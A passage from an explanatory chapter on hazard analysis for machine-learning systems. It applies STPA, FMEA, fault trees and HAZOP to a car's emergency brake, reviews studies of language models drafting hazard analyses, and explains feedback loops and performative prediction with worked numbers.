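| Too early, too late or out of order | Starts braking after the last point at which the car could stop (H-1) | Starts braking after the last point at which the car could stop (H-1) | Releases a new detector before the brake software that can read its reports (H-1, H-2) |
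| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Stops braking while the pedestrian is still in the path (H-1) | Lifts off the pedal while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian (H-1) | Ends the roll-out while some cars still have a faulty version (H-1) |

Each entry has five parts: a controller, a type, an action, a context and a link to a hazard. Analysts most often get the context wrong. "The brake controller does not brake, resulting in a collision" gives an outcome but doesn't specify when braking was needed. "The brake controller does not brake because it has wrongly recorded the road as clear" gives a cause, which belongs in step 4. The context should be the actual state of the world, such as "when a pedestrian is in the car's path".

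When an action has a strength or a direction, analysts should also consider whether it could be too weak, too strong or uneven. If an emergency braking system brakes on time but with half the necessary force, the car still hits the pedestrian. Analysts should also keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists. For example, the first entry should stay even though the driver can brake, because the driver may be looking elsewhere.

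Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, since a faulty command must be missing, given when it should not be, badly timed or of the wrong duration. The list of contexts has no such guarantee, so if nobody on the team thinks of people in wheelchairs, the analysis will leave them out.

Inverting an unsafe control action gives a constraint on one controller. For example, the brake controller must start braking before the last point at which the car could stop, and the update team must not release a version that is slower to report pedestrians on unlit roads. An analysis of the car alone would not include the second constraint.

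### Step 4: write loss scenarios

Analysts now ask why each unsafe control action could happen. This is the least structured part of the original method, so Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts the answers by where in the control loop things go wrong. In each place, analysts look for causes with and without a failed component. For a car that does not brake when a pedestrian is in its path, the result might be:

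| Place in the loop | What happens | Cause with a failure | Cause without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The detector reports the pedestrian, but the brake controller sends no command | The processor crashes | The driver is pressing the accelerator, which overrides the emergency brake |
| Feedback | A pedestrian is in the path, but the detector does not report one | A heater fails and the glass in front of the camera mists over | The training data contained few people pushing bicycles |
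| Control path | The brake controller sends the command, but the brakes do not receive it | A cable breaks | Another program's command has priority |
| Controlled process | The brakes receive the command, but the car does not slow enough | Brake fluid leaks | The road is icy |

These entries are only starting points. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list single causes, which hides how they combine. The misted glass, for example, could develop into a full scenario:

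> On a cold morning, the heater that keeps the glass clear in front of the camera fails. A pedestrian crossing the road appears in the images as a faint blur, and the detector reports no pedestrian. The brake controller cannot distinguish "no pedestrian" from "no clear view", so it records the road as clear and does not brake. The car's self-check tests only whether images arrive, so no warning light comes on. The driver, who trusts the emergency brake, is looking at the navigation screen, and the car hits the pedestrian.

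The heater broke, but the other links in this scenario are design choices, and the manufacturer could change them without making a better heater.

In the next scenario, every component works as specified. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score and reports those that score above a threshold.

Drivers complain that the emergency brake reacts to shadows, and managers tell the update team to halve needless braking. The team does this by raising the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. On the test set, the share of pedestrians the detector never reports rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. This is within the specified limit of 2 per cent, so the team releases the update. However, few of the test recordings show unlit roads, and the test does not measure how early the detector reports a pedestrian. One night, a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (45 miles an hour) towards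 a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road. The pedestrian's score passes 0.5 when the car is 40 metres away but does not pass 0.7 until it is 24 metres away. The brake controller reacts at once, but the car is already too close to stop.

The brakes take 0.3 seconds to reach full force, during which the car travels 6 metres. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it then needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, or 31 metres in all. With the old threshold it would have stopped 9 metres short of the pedestrian. With the new one, only 18 metres remain for full braking, and the car's speed on impact is

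√(20² − 2 × 8 × 18) = √112 ≈ 10.6 metres a second, or about 24 miles an hour.

An analysis that stops at "the model misclassifies the pedestrian", as many would, misses more useful causes. In the misted-glass scenario, that explanation is true, but it suggests only improving the model and doesn't lead anyone to the self-check or the missing warning. In the threshold scenario, it is false, because the detector correctly reports the pedestrian, but too late. The more useful causes are the managers' target, the small number of night-time tests and a specification that ignored distance.

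Two controllers can also cause a loss when each follows a sensible rule. Suppose a driver feels the automatic emergency brake engage and lifts their foot off the brake pedal, trusting the car to finish the stop. If the brake controller takes the lifted foot to mean the driver wants to keep going, the car will stop braking.

To find such causes when no component has failed, Thomas suggests assuming that the component worked and asking what input would produce the unwanted output. For the Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal, the analyst would note that a working sensor sends the signal when vibration exceeds a limit, then ask specialists what could shake the legs in mid-air. They could name the parachute opening and the legs unfolding. The original safety assessment used methods that look for component failures, and it overlooked the missing software requirement.

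According to Thomas, in every project that used it, this more structured search has found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. The listed projects cover nuclear power, aviation, cars and online software, and some of the flaws were in aircraft control systems that had already passed certification. This is encouraging, but Thomas helped create the method and doesn't report how many scenarios the search missed.

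### From scenarios to testable requirements

"The car must detect pedestrians reliably at night" is too vague to test. A testable requirement states the conditions, the response, a number and a way to check it. The scenarios above could lead to these six:

| | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| R-1 | At 45 miles an hour on a dry, level road, the brake controller commands full braking at least 33 metres before a pedestrian who is in the car's path and in open view. It does so in at least 99 per cent of approaches for every combination of lighting and clothing. | Drive at a moving dummy in daylight, under street lights and on an unlit road, with the dummy in light and then dark clothes |
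| R-2 | The car brakes hard on a clear road less than once in 100,000 miles. | Run the software on 300,000 miles of recorded driving |
| R-3 | If the detector can no longer find a standard dummy at 40 metres because the camera's view is blurred, the car warns the driver within 5 seconds. | Place increasingly cloudy filters over the camera |
| R-4 | The update team releases no version that first reports the dummy more than 1 metre later than the installed version does, in any combination of lighting and clothing. | Run both versions on the same recordings |
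| R-5 | Once emergency braking starts, it continues until the car stops or the path is clear, even if the driver lifts off the brake pedal. | Lift off the pedal at several moments during a staged stop |
| R-6 | If the driver brakes hard and the emergency brake has not acted, the car sends the previous 10 seconds of video to the update team. | Stage 50 such stops and count the videos that arrive |

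The 33 metres in R-1 are the 31 the car needs plus a margin of 2. R-1 says "every combination" because a low average failure rate can include a much higher rate in one combination. Three kinds of lighting and two of clothing make six combinations. If the car failed 6 per cent of the time with dark clothes on unlit roads and never in the other five, its average failure rate across all six would be only 1 per cent.

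The number of test runs follows from the required success rate. If a car succeeded in only 99 per cent of approaches, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 per cent. So 299 approaches without a failure are good evidence for R-1 in one combination, and all six combinations need 1,794. A single failure raises the number for that combination to 473. Similarly for R-2, a car that braked needlessly once in 100,000 miles would do so three times in 300,000 miles on average, and the chance of it never doing so over that distance is also about 5 per cent. These calculations assume independent trials, so the testers should vary the dummy, the road and the weather instead of repeating one run.

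R-6 fills the gap in the control structure. A driver's sudden braking is an imperfect sign that the detector missed someone, but it gives the update team some evidence to weigh against complaints about needless braking.

Regulators use some of the same quantities. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the US rules test automatic emergency braking for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 miles an hour and for vehicles ahead at up to 90. NHTSA also wants the systems to warn of their own malfunctions and to work better in the dark. In November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline for carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031.

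### PHASE: adding the people who build the model

STPA's usual examples are aircraft and power plants, so an analyst of a machine-learning system has to decide what counts as a controller or a loss. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, wrote a guide for this called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They developed it by applying STPA to three systems:

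- In the Netherlands, a linear regression model, which predicts from a weighted sum of measurements, warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis.
- In Canada, a program trained by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error guided by a reward, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes.
- Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, help artists to draft storyboards for videos.

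PHASE keeps all four steps of STPA and adds kinds of loss that traditional safety analysis seldom considers, such as lost privacy, autonomy or creative diversity. It also suggests separate system boundaries for collecting data, developing the model and using it. The researchers drew a control diagram for each of the three boundaries in each case, nine in total. They sorted the unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and poor communication between teams.

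The sepsis case shows why the earlier boundaries matter. The model is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect an infection. If a data team includes clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion, the model might rely on them and do well in tests but give no early warning on the ward. An analysis of the ward alone would show the late alarm but not its cause.

The same case shows that an arrow's direction can depend on policy. The alarm is feedback to the doctors if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm controls them, and the analyst has to look for unsafe alarms as well as unsafe decisions.

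In several of the diagrams, Rismani and colleagues found no feedback from the people who train a model to the people who made its dataset. The emergency brake could have the same gap. If a contractor labels the images and never learns which labels caused errors, it will keep making the same mistakes.

Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA needs only modest changes for AI systems, but their cases support the narrower claim that its concepts can describe three very different systems. They did not test whether PHASE finds more hazards than another method, whether separate teams would get similar results, or whether the hazards they found later occurred. The lead author carried out the analyses, and only four graduate students tried an early draft of the guide. Rismani and colleagues also note that arrows for control and feedback poorly represent joint decisions and social influence. None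 of the cases involved an AI agent, although later work such as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to frontier AI systems.

### RL-STPA: testing a controller that nobody can read

PHASE doesn't solve the problem of finding out what a learned component will do. Thomas's technique of working back from an output to an input works for a touchdown sensor because engineers know the rule that connects the two. A neural network has no rule that engineers can read, so they have to search for the dangerous inputs by experiment.

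In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) developed such a search for controllers trained by reinforcement learning and tried it on a simulated drone that delivers a package through a forest. One neural network turns sensor readings directly into flight commands, with no separate modules for detecting trees and steering around them. Coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle counts as a hazard.

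RL-STPA makes three changes to the standard method. Analysts divide the mission into phases instead of drawing a control structure. The drone's phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Analysts then test the network in each phase under changing conditions, such as stronger wind or noisier sensors. Finally, they use the results to change the reward and the training conditions, retrain the network and test it again.

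The researchers report results only for avoiding obstacles. With a single tree in the way, success fell sharply as the wind increased:

| Wind speed (metres a second) | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful flights | 100% | 100% | 95% | 55% | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, 90 per cent of flights succeeded. Most failures seem to have come from steering too weakly or too strongly.

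Senczyszyn and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres a second, around obstacles like those in its training. The drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree even in windless flights that counted as successes, so the hazard they had defined occurred in the easiest condition. The windless test also had only 20 flights. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, by the same reasoning as for the 299 approaches.

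Their table of unsafe control actions also leaves out the case of a drone that turns away from a tree correctly but straightens out too soon. That case belongs in the row for actions that stop too soon or last too long, but the row instead lists avoidance that is too weak, which Leveson and Thomas would put under "given".

The most important untested claim is that the cycle of testing and retraining makes the drone safer. The researchers added training in stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left out the results for lack of space. They did not fly a real drone, and they report no results for sensor noise or actuator faults, although both are part of the method.

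Replacing the control structure with mission phases also removes the people from the analysis. Someone chose the reward, the training winds and the limit for deployment, and each choice could be an unsafe control action. For the emergency brake, engineers would do better to keep the control structure and add RL-STPA's tests to it. They could vary the light, the rain and the dummy's clothes in small steps and, at each setting, record the distance at which the detector first picks up the dummy. These tests would show that the new threshold is dangerous on unlit roads, and the control structure would show why the update team wanted to raise it.

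## Choosing a hazard-analysis method and judging its results

Engineers used failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees and HAZOP to find hazards long before STPA, and they still do. An engineer could apply any of these methods to the emergency brake. Each starts the analysis from a different point, so they tend to find different hazards.

### Three older methods

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts list every component, the ways it could fail and the effect of each failure on the whole system. They often score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. If the heater in front of the camera fails, the glass mists over and the car may hit someone. Scores of 5, 2 and 4 would give this failure 40 out of a possible 125. FMEA easily finds single broken parts like this heater, but it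 tends to miss hazards that arise only when several causes combine, and hazards in which nothing breaks, as when the update team raised the detector's threshold. The priority numbers can also mislead. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) gave an attacker posing as a sensor only 15 points because such an attack seemed very unlikely, while a failed warning display got 18.

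A *fault tree* works from one unwanted event down to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. Suppose a pedestrian is in a car's path. The car hits them if the emergency brake does not act AND the driver does not brake. The emergency brake does not act if the camera's view is blocked (1 time in 1,000) OR the processor has crashed (1 time in 10,000). If the driver fails to brake 1 time in 10, the probability of a collision is (0.001 + 0.0001) × 0.1 = 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000. This assumes the driver's failures are independent of the camera's. If fog usually causes the blocked view, and drivers in fog fail to brake half the time, the probability is 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00051, more than four times as high. Fault trees are good at finding combinations of failures, and *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime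 Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes them as especially effective for systems that consist mostly of hardware. They miss unwanted events that nobody chose as a starting point. They also handle gradual problems poorly, such as a detector that reports a pedestrian 16 metres later than it used to.

In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a small team of specialists looks for deviations from what the designers intended. The team goes through the design one element at a time and combines guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", with the properties of each element. For the detector's report, "no" suggests a missed pedestrian, "more distance" suggests a pedestrian who is closer than the report states, and "late" suggests the delayed report that made the new threshold dangerous. HAZOP therefore makes problems of quantity and timing easy to find,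 even when every part works. But because the team follows materials or signals through the design, it could identify the late report without asking why managers wanted less needless braking.

Teams can also combine methods. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position during breast X-rays, because radiation prevents staff from holding them. They used SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP for computer-based systems, to find technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to find unsafe actions in the interaction between the robot and its users. Many of the hazards came from premature or badly timed actions and from people misreading the robot's state, which an FMEA of the robot's parts would probably have missed.

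### HILLS: a HAZOP for learned components

Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapted HAZOP to machine learning in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They tried their version, HILLS, on an underwater vehicle that must find and enter a dock by itself. A neural network detects and locates objects in the vehicle's camera images, and a planning program uses the results to choose a path.

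HILLS applies HAZOP separately at three levels: the vehicle as a whole, the work of building the model, and the inside of the network. The analysis includes entries like these:

| Level | Deviation | Possible result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No data flow from the camera | Erratic path | The sensor cuts out briefly | Add acoustic guidance |
| Building the model | Wrong label on an image | Low accuracy | Someone makes a labelling mistake | Check the labels |
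| Inside the network | Imprecise feature extraction | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | Use a deeper network |

The researchers redefined some of the old guide words and added five: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has changed) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

The middle level is the most useful addition, because it leads analysts to hazards that begin long before the vehicle enters the water. The innermost level adds less, because an entry such as "too few layers" is only a guess until someone trains and tests a deeper network, and an analyst could write the same entry for almost any model. Qi and colleagues say analysts may skip this level if they have already dealt with every hazard at the other two. They also call the choice of guide words quite subjective, and the probabilities they use to link causes across levels are only illustrative.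 HILLS is a helpful template, but the case study does not measure how many hazards it finds that an ordinary HAZOP would miss.

### Comparing STPA with the older methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, on a different system each time. The systems were a train's door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. For each task, the groups had about two hours to write safety requirements for the software. The averages were:

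| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements found | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA took the longest but produced the largest share of the requirements per hour, at 23 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for FMEA and 16 per cent for fault trees.

The first row, which the researchers call recall, shows how much each group wrote compared with the others. Recall normally means the share of the real requirements that a method finds, but these three figures add up to exactly 100 per cent. This is possible only if no two methods produced the same requirement, or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. In either case, a group could score well by writing many unimportant requirements. The averages come from only nine group reports, three for each method, by students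 with little experience of safety analysis.

Sulaman and colleagues had one experienced analyst apply FMEA and another apply STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. The FMEA listed 21 hazards and the STPA 22, in about the same time by a rough estimate. In the researchers' table of matches, 11 of the STPA hazards correspond to 13 of the FMEA ones, because some STPA hazards were worded more generally. The other 11 STPA hazards appeared only in the STPA, and the other 8 FMEA hazards only in the FMEA. The STPA gave more detailed causes, but the researchers saw no major difference in the types of hazard. Because only one person used each method, nobody can tell whether the differences came from the methods or from the analysts.

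Some other comparisons favour STPA more strongly. In one that Sulaman and colleagues describe, STPA produced 19 safety requirements for an air-traffic procedure that were missing from both official analyses. However, Sulaman and colleagues note that people who had helped develop STPA took part in the earlier comparisons of this kind. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2022) covers automatic emergency brakes, but it evaluates the methods using a theory of why people adopt new technology, and a method that engineers like to use might still miss hazards.

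These results are weak evidence about learned systems. The students' experiment and the collision-avoidance comparison treated software as something that either follows its design or contains a defect. Neither covered training data, confidence thresholds or distribution shift, so they can't show which method best finds the hazards these create. STPA is worth using on the emergency brake because the method's control structure can include the update team and the team's missing feedback. An FMEA is still a good way to check the heater and the cables, and a fault tree becomes useful once engineers know how often such parts fail.

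### Objections to STPA

Different analysts may draw different control structures for the same system and so find different hazards. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), which concerns software that adjusts itself while running, suggests giving analysts a standard structure to start from and a minimum set of unsafe control actions and causes to consider. This should make results more consistent, but the paper did not test it by having several analysts repeat the analysis. In *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019), engineers who had used STPA concluded that the completeness of its results depends on the participants' expertise and imagination, and noted that other methods have drawn the same criticism.

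Nobody can show that a list of hazards is complete, whichever method produced it. But differences between analysts can give a rough idea of how many hazards are missing. If a second, independent team finds half of the hazards on the first team's list, it has probably found about half of all the hazards there are. So if the teams find *a* and *b* hazards, with *m* in common, the total is roughly

*a* × *b* / *m*

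In the collision-avoidance comparison, STPA found 22 hazards. FMEA found 19, counting items that match the same STPA hazard as one, and 11 were on both lists. This overlap gives an estimated total of 22 × 19 / 11 = 38 hazards. The two lists contain 30 different hazards, so about 8 may still be missing. The true number is probably higher, because both analysts are likely to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, which inflates the overlap.

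Another objection is that STPA is slow. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that researchers found it potentially useful but too time-consuming for rapid development, and that developers often lack the expertise. Leveson and Thomas claim that it takes less time than the older methods, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). Which method is faster may depend on the size of the system. The students were slower with STPA on small systems, but an FMEA needs an entry for every way each part could fail, so it grows with the number of parts. An STPA analyst can stop looking into a cause as soon as an effective remedy is clear.

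A company can also start small. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends beginning with the most serious losses and cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. According to the report on the pilot, doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that is right, the analysis took little effort for its benefit, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and Thomas co-wrote the report.

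### When to estimate probabilities

STPA does not produce probabilities, and nobody could sensibly estimate them for many of its scenarios, such as managers demanding less needless braking. But a regulator with a limit on deaths per mile, or a manufacturer with money for only one improvement, needs to know how large each risk is. A quantitative estimate is the better tool when the events happen often enough to count and future conditions will resemble those in which engineers counted them.

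Suppose the camera's heater fails on 1 cold trip in 10,000, and the manufacturer's cars make 50 million cold trips a year. The glass then mists over on 5,000 trips a year. A second heater that fails independently would reduce this to one trip every two years. A self-check that detects 99 per cent of misted cameras and switches on a warning would leave 50 trips a year without a warning. The second heater looks much better for misting, but it does nothing about mud or snow on the glass, which the self-check might also detect. Engineers therefore need a list of hazards before they can use numbers like these to choose between remedies.

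The case for quantitative analysis is stronger for learned components because, unlike conventional software, they have a measurable error rate. STPA can identify conditions worth testing separately, such as unlit roads, and tests can then measure how often a pedestrian detector fails in each.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Much of the work in STPA is writing and checking long lists, so researchers have tried to speed it up with language models. In an early test, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two analysts judged a model's suggestions for a simple water heater. More recent studies have used many more cases.

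For *SAFARI* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues collected 3,000 hazard assessments from car-industry projects and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. Every case involves a car that produces drive force when it should not, but the traffic, weather and speed vary. The models had to describe the hazard and then classify its risk under ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles. The standard combines severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people could avoid the harm). The result is a level from A to D, where D is the strictest, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough.

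The models were very good at naming the people at risk, and several scored above 0.97 out of 1. They were much worse at explaining how the harm would happen. Wu and colleagues call the models' explanations plausible, but the best score for matching the experts' chain of events was only 0.20. A common error was leaving out details that made the situation dangerous.

The models also classified risk poorly. The best macro-F1 score for the final level was 0.261, where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones. The models often misjudged controllability. Human experts found the task much less ambiguous, since pairs of reviewers agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations before a senior engineer settled the rest.

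Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous kind of error more common. The share of level A, B and C cases they put into QM, which calls for no special safety measures, rose from 14.9 per cent with only a few examples to follow to 41.0 per cent when they also had to write out their reasoning. For level C, the highest in the collection, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent. Yet one model's accuracy improved from 24 to 53 per cent, probably because QM was often the right answer. A company that compared only accuracy could therefore choose the setting that puts more of the serious hazards into QM. Newer models may do better, but a company should check this on its own cases.

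The choice of model also affects how many hazards a tool lists. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a program that prompts a language model for a control structure. The program then creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it can't skip a type. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the program creates no entries for that controller.

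The study tested five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. These counts don't show whether the longer list contains more real hazards or just more repetition. At five minutes per entry, an engineer would need less than 4 hours to check 45 entries and more than 15 hours to check 183.

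### Analysing the tool itself

A tool that drafts the hazard analysis influences which safeguards a product gets, so its mistakes can lead to losses. Tetteh and colleagues describe tools that cite standards that do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, or keep no record of which model produced which result. They therefore applied STPA to the tool, with the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer among the controllers. For a tool that analyses the emergency brake, the unsafe control actions might include these:

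- The tool lists no hazards for the update team when that team can release a dangerous version.
- The tool classifies the threshold scenario as QM when the new threshold could kill someone on an unlit road.
- The tool delivers its analysis after the manufacturer has released the software.
- The engineer stops reviewing the list before reaching an entry that describes a real hazard.

The researchers used their own analysis to derive eight rules for running the tool, such as recording every call to the model. They also wrote 21 rules for the analysis itself, including one against inventing facts, and tested them with 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes. Adding the 21 rules to the model's instructions raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. The rules made the tool's responses safer,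 but the test did not measure whether the tool found more of the real hazards.

The researchers did not reproduce another result when they repeated the experiment. In an early trial, the tool seemed to identify all eight kinds of problem in its own operation only when it had the full set of rules. In a more tightly controlled run, it identified six with no rules and three with the full set. The researchers concluded that much of the variation was random, so a company evaluating such a tool should run each test several times.

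The tool can also make a missing answer look like a safe one. One model's responses broke off in eight entries, and the program recorded these as "not applicable" and left a trace in its log. An engineer who does not check the log could conclude that these entries involve no hazard. The brake controller made a similar error when it treated the lack of a clear view as the absence of a pedestrian.

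For now, engineers should draw the control structure and write their own list of hazards before they look at the model's, so that they don't overlook the same hazards it does. They can then use the model to suggest additions, and decide the risk levels themselves. They can also test the model on an older product whose hazards they already know, and count how many it misses.

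## Predicting how the model and its environment will change each other

A hazard analysis describes a system at one point in time, but a model in use changes its environment, and therefore the data that engineers will later use to judge and retrain it. The emergency brake had a simple feedback loop, because the pedestrians that its detector missed left no record for the next training set. Engineers can find many of these loops before launch and calculate where some of them will lead.

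### Finding the loops

The search has five steps:

1. List the model's outputs and every decision that each one affects, including informal ones.
2. For each decision, write down what it changes, both in the world and in the records.
3. Follow each change to the data that someone will use to evaluate or retrain the model, and note how long it takes to get there.
4. Mark each link "same" if a rise in one thing raises the next, and "opposite" if it lowers it. A loop with an odd number of "opposite" links is *balancing*, which means that it counteracts a change. Any other loop is *reinforcing*, which means that it amplifies one.
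5. Estimate the loop's strength. If the prediction rose by ten points, how far would the next round of data move?

Step 2 takes the most imagination. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, list six kinds of loop, which can serve as prompts:

| What the decision changes | Example | Name of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the data | Patients whom a clinic serves badly go elsewhere | Sampling |
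| A person's characteristics | A refused loan leaves the applicant poorer | Individual |
| A recorded input | An alert makes nurses take more measurements, and the model uses their number | Feature |
| Which outcomes anyone records | A bank learns about repayment only from the loans it approved | Model |
| The outcome itself | A high interest rate causes a default | Outcome |
| How people present themselves | A patient exaggerates symptoms to get follow-up care | Adversarial |

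*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a reinforcing loop. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 per cent. The model, trained on data from 2015 to 2020, predicts 9 per cent for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like them. When the hospital retrains the model on data from 2020 to 2025, the prediction for such patients falls to 0 per cent. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't learn this from patients who never receive it.

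Every link in that loop is a "same" link, because lower predicted survival leads to less ECMO, less ECMO leads to fewer survivors, and fewer survivors lead to a lower prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues use the case as an illustration and don't measure how often such loops occur. Fybish and Susnjak do cite some direct evidence, from research on resuscitation in which self-fulfilling prophecies affected whether patients survived.

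### A hospital alert that cancels its own benefit

Balcarcel and colleagues' other example is a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the blood pressure never drops, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The loop has one "opposite" link, from treatment to harm, so it is balancing.

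Suppose a hospital has 100 high-risk patients a year, of whom 40 would deteriorate without early treatment. The model sends an alert when the predicted risk is 30 per cent or more, and treatment prompted by alerts halves the number who deteriorate. Each year the hospital retrains the model on the latest year's records:

| Year | Predicted risk | Alerts | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
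| Before launch | none | no | 40 |
| 1 | 40% | yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | no | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | no | 40 |

In year 2 the model correctly fits the year-1 data, in which only 20 per cent of these patients deteriorated. But that was their risk *with* treatment, and the hospital uses it to decide who needs treatment. The alerts for these patients therefore stop, so they go untreated and more of them deteriorate.

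This balancing loop is unsafe because it resists the improvement in patients' health. Analysts often miss this danger because they assume that a loop that resists change is safe. It is also a mistake to look for loops only through retraining. Even if the hospital never retrains the model, managers will compare a predicted risk of 40 per cent with an observed 20 per cent, and may switch the model off because it seems inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that prompt the most successful treatment can have the lowest apparent accuracy.

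### Stable models and optimal models

A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome that it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this old idea from economics into machine learning. Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that results from deploying model *θ*, and Error(*θ*, *D*) is the model's average prediction error on data from *D*. Machine-learning researchers call this error the loss, which is unrelated to the losses in a hazard analysis.

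A model *θ*\* is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that *θ*\* produces:

Error(*θ*\*, *D*(*θ*\*)) ≤ Error(*θ*, *D*(*θ*\*)) for every *θ*

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data that the other model itself would produce:

Error(*θ*\*, *D*(*θ*\*)) ≤ Error(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) for every *θ*

Retraining a stable model on data collected while it is in use returns the same model. Engineers can therefore test for stability by collecting current data, fitting a new model and checking whether it beats the one in use. Optimality is much harder to test, because current data don't show how people would respond to a different model. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where nothing one hears challenges what one believes. The ECMO model that predicts no survivors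 is stable in this way, because its data contain no survivors.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two kinds of model can differ, and the same arithmetic works for loans. Suppose a bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher default rate, and the extra interest causes more borrowers to default. In a high-risk group, 70 per cent would default if the bank predicted 50 per cent, and every 10 points that the prediction rises above 50 adds 2 points to the default rate. In a low-risk group, 30 per cent would default if the bank predicted 50 per cent, and every 10 points that the prediction falls below 50 takes 2 points off.

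If the bank predicts 75 per cent for the high-risk group, the extra interest adds 5 percentage points to the default rate, and 75 per cent default, as predicted. That model is stable, with an average squared error of 0.1875. If the bank instead predicts 83.3 per cent, 76.7 per cent default. This prediction is too high, but the average squared error falls to 0.1833, the lowest possible, because default is closer to certain and therefore easier to predict.

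The optimal model thus gains accuracy by making more high-risk borrowers default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. In the hospital, steering would help the patients, because the model with the lowest squared error always predicts 30 per cent, which is 10 points too high but just enough to keep the alerts on. Both definitions count only prediction error, so an engineer who wants fewer defaults or fewer deteriorating patients has to measure those separately.

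A model that is stable under retraining can still have high error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error on the data its own deployment produces.

### When repeated retraining settles down

The hospital's model alternated for ever, but other loops settle. Suppose a video platform predicts how many minutes people will watch a video, and gives videos with long predicted times a more prominent place. The video's quality alone would hold viewers for 10 minutes, and each predicted minute adds *e* minutes through prominence. After each retraining, the new prediction is

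next = 10 + *e* × current

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | settles at 20 |
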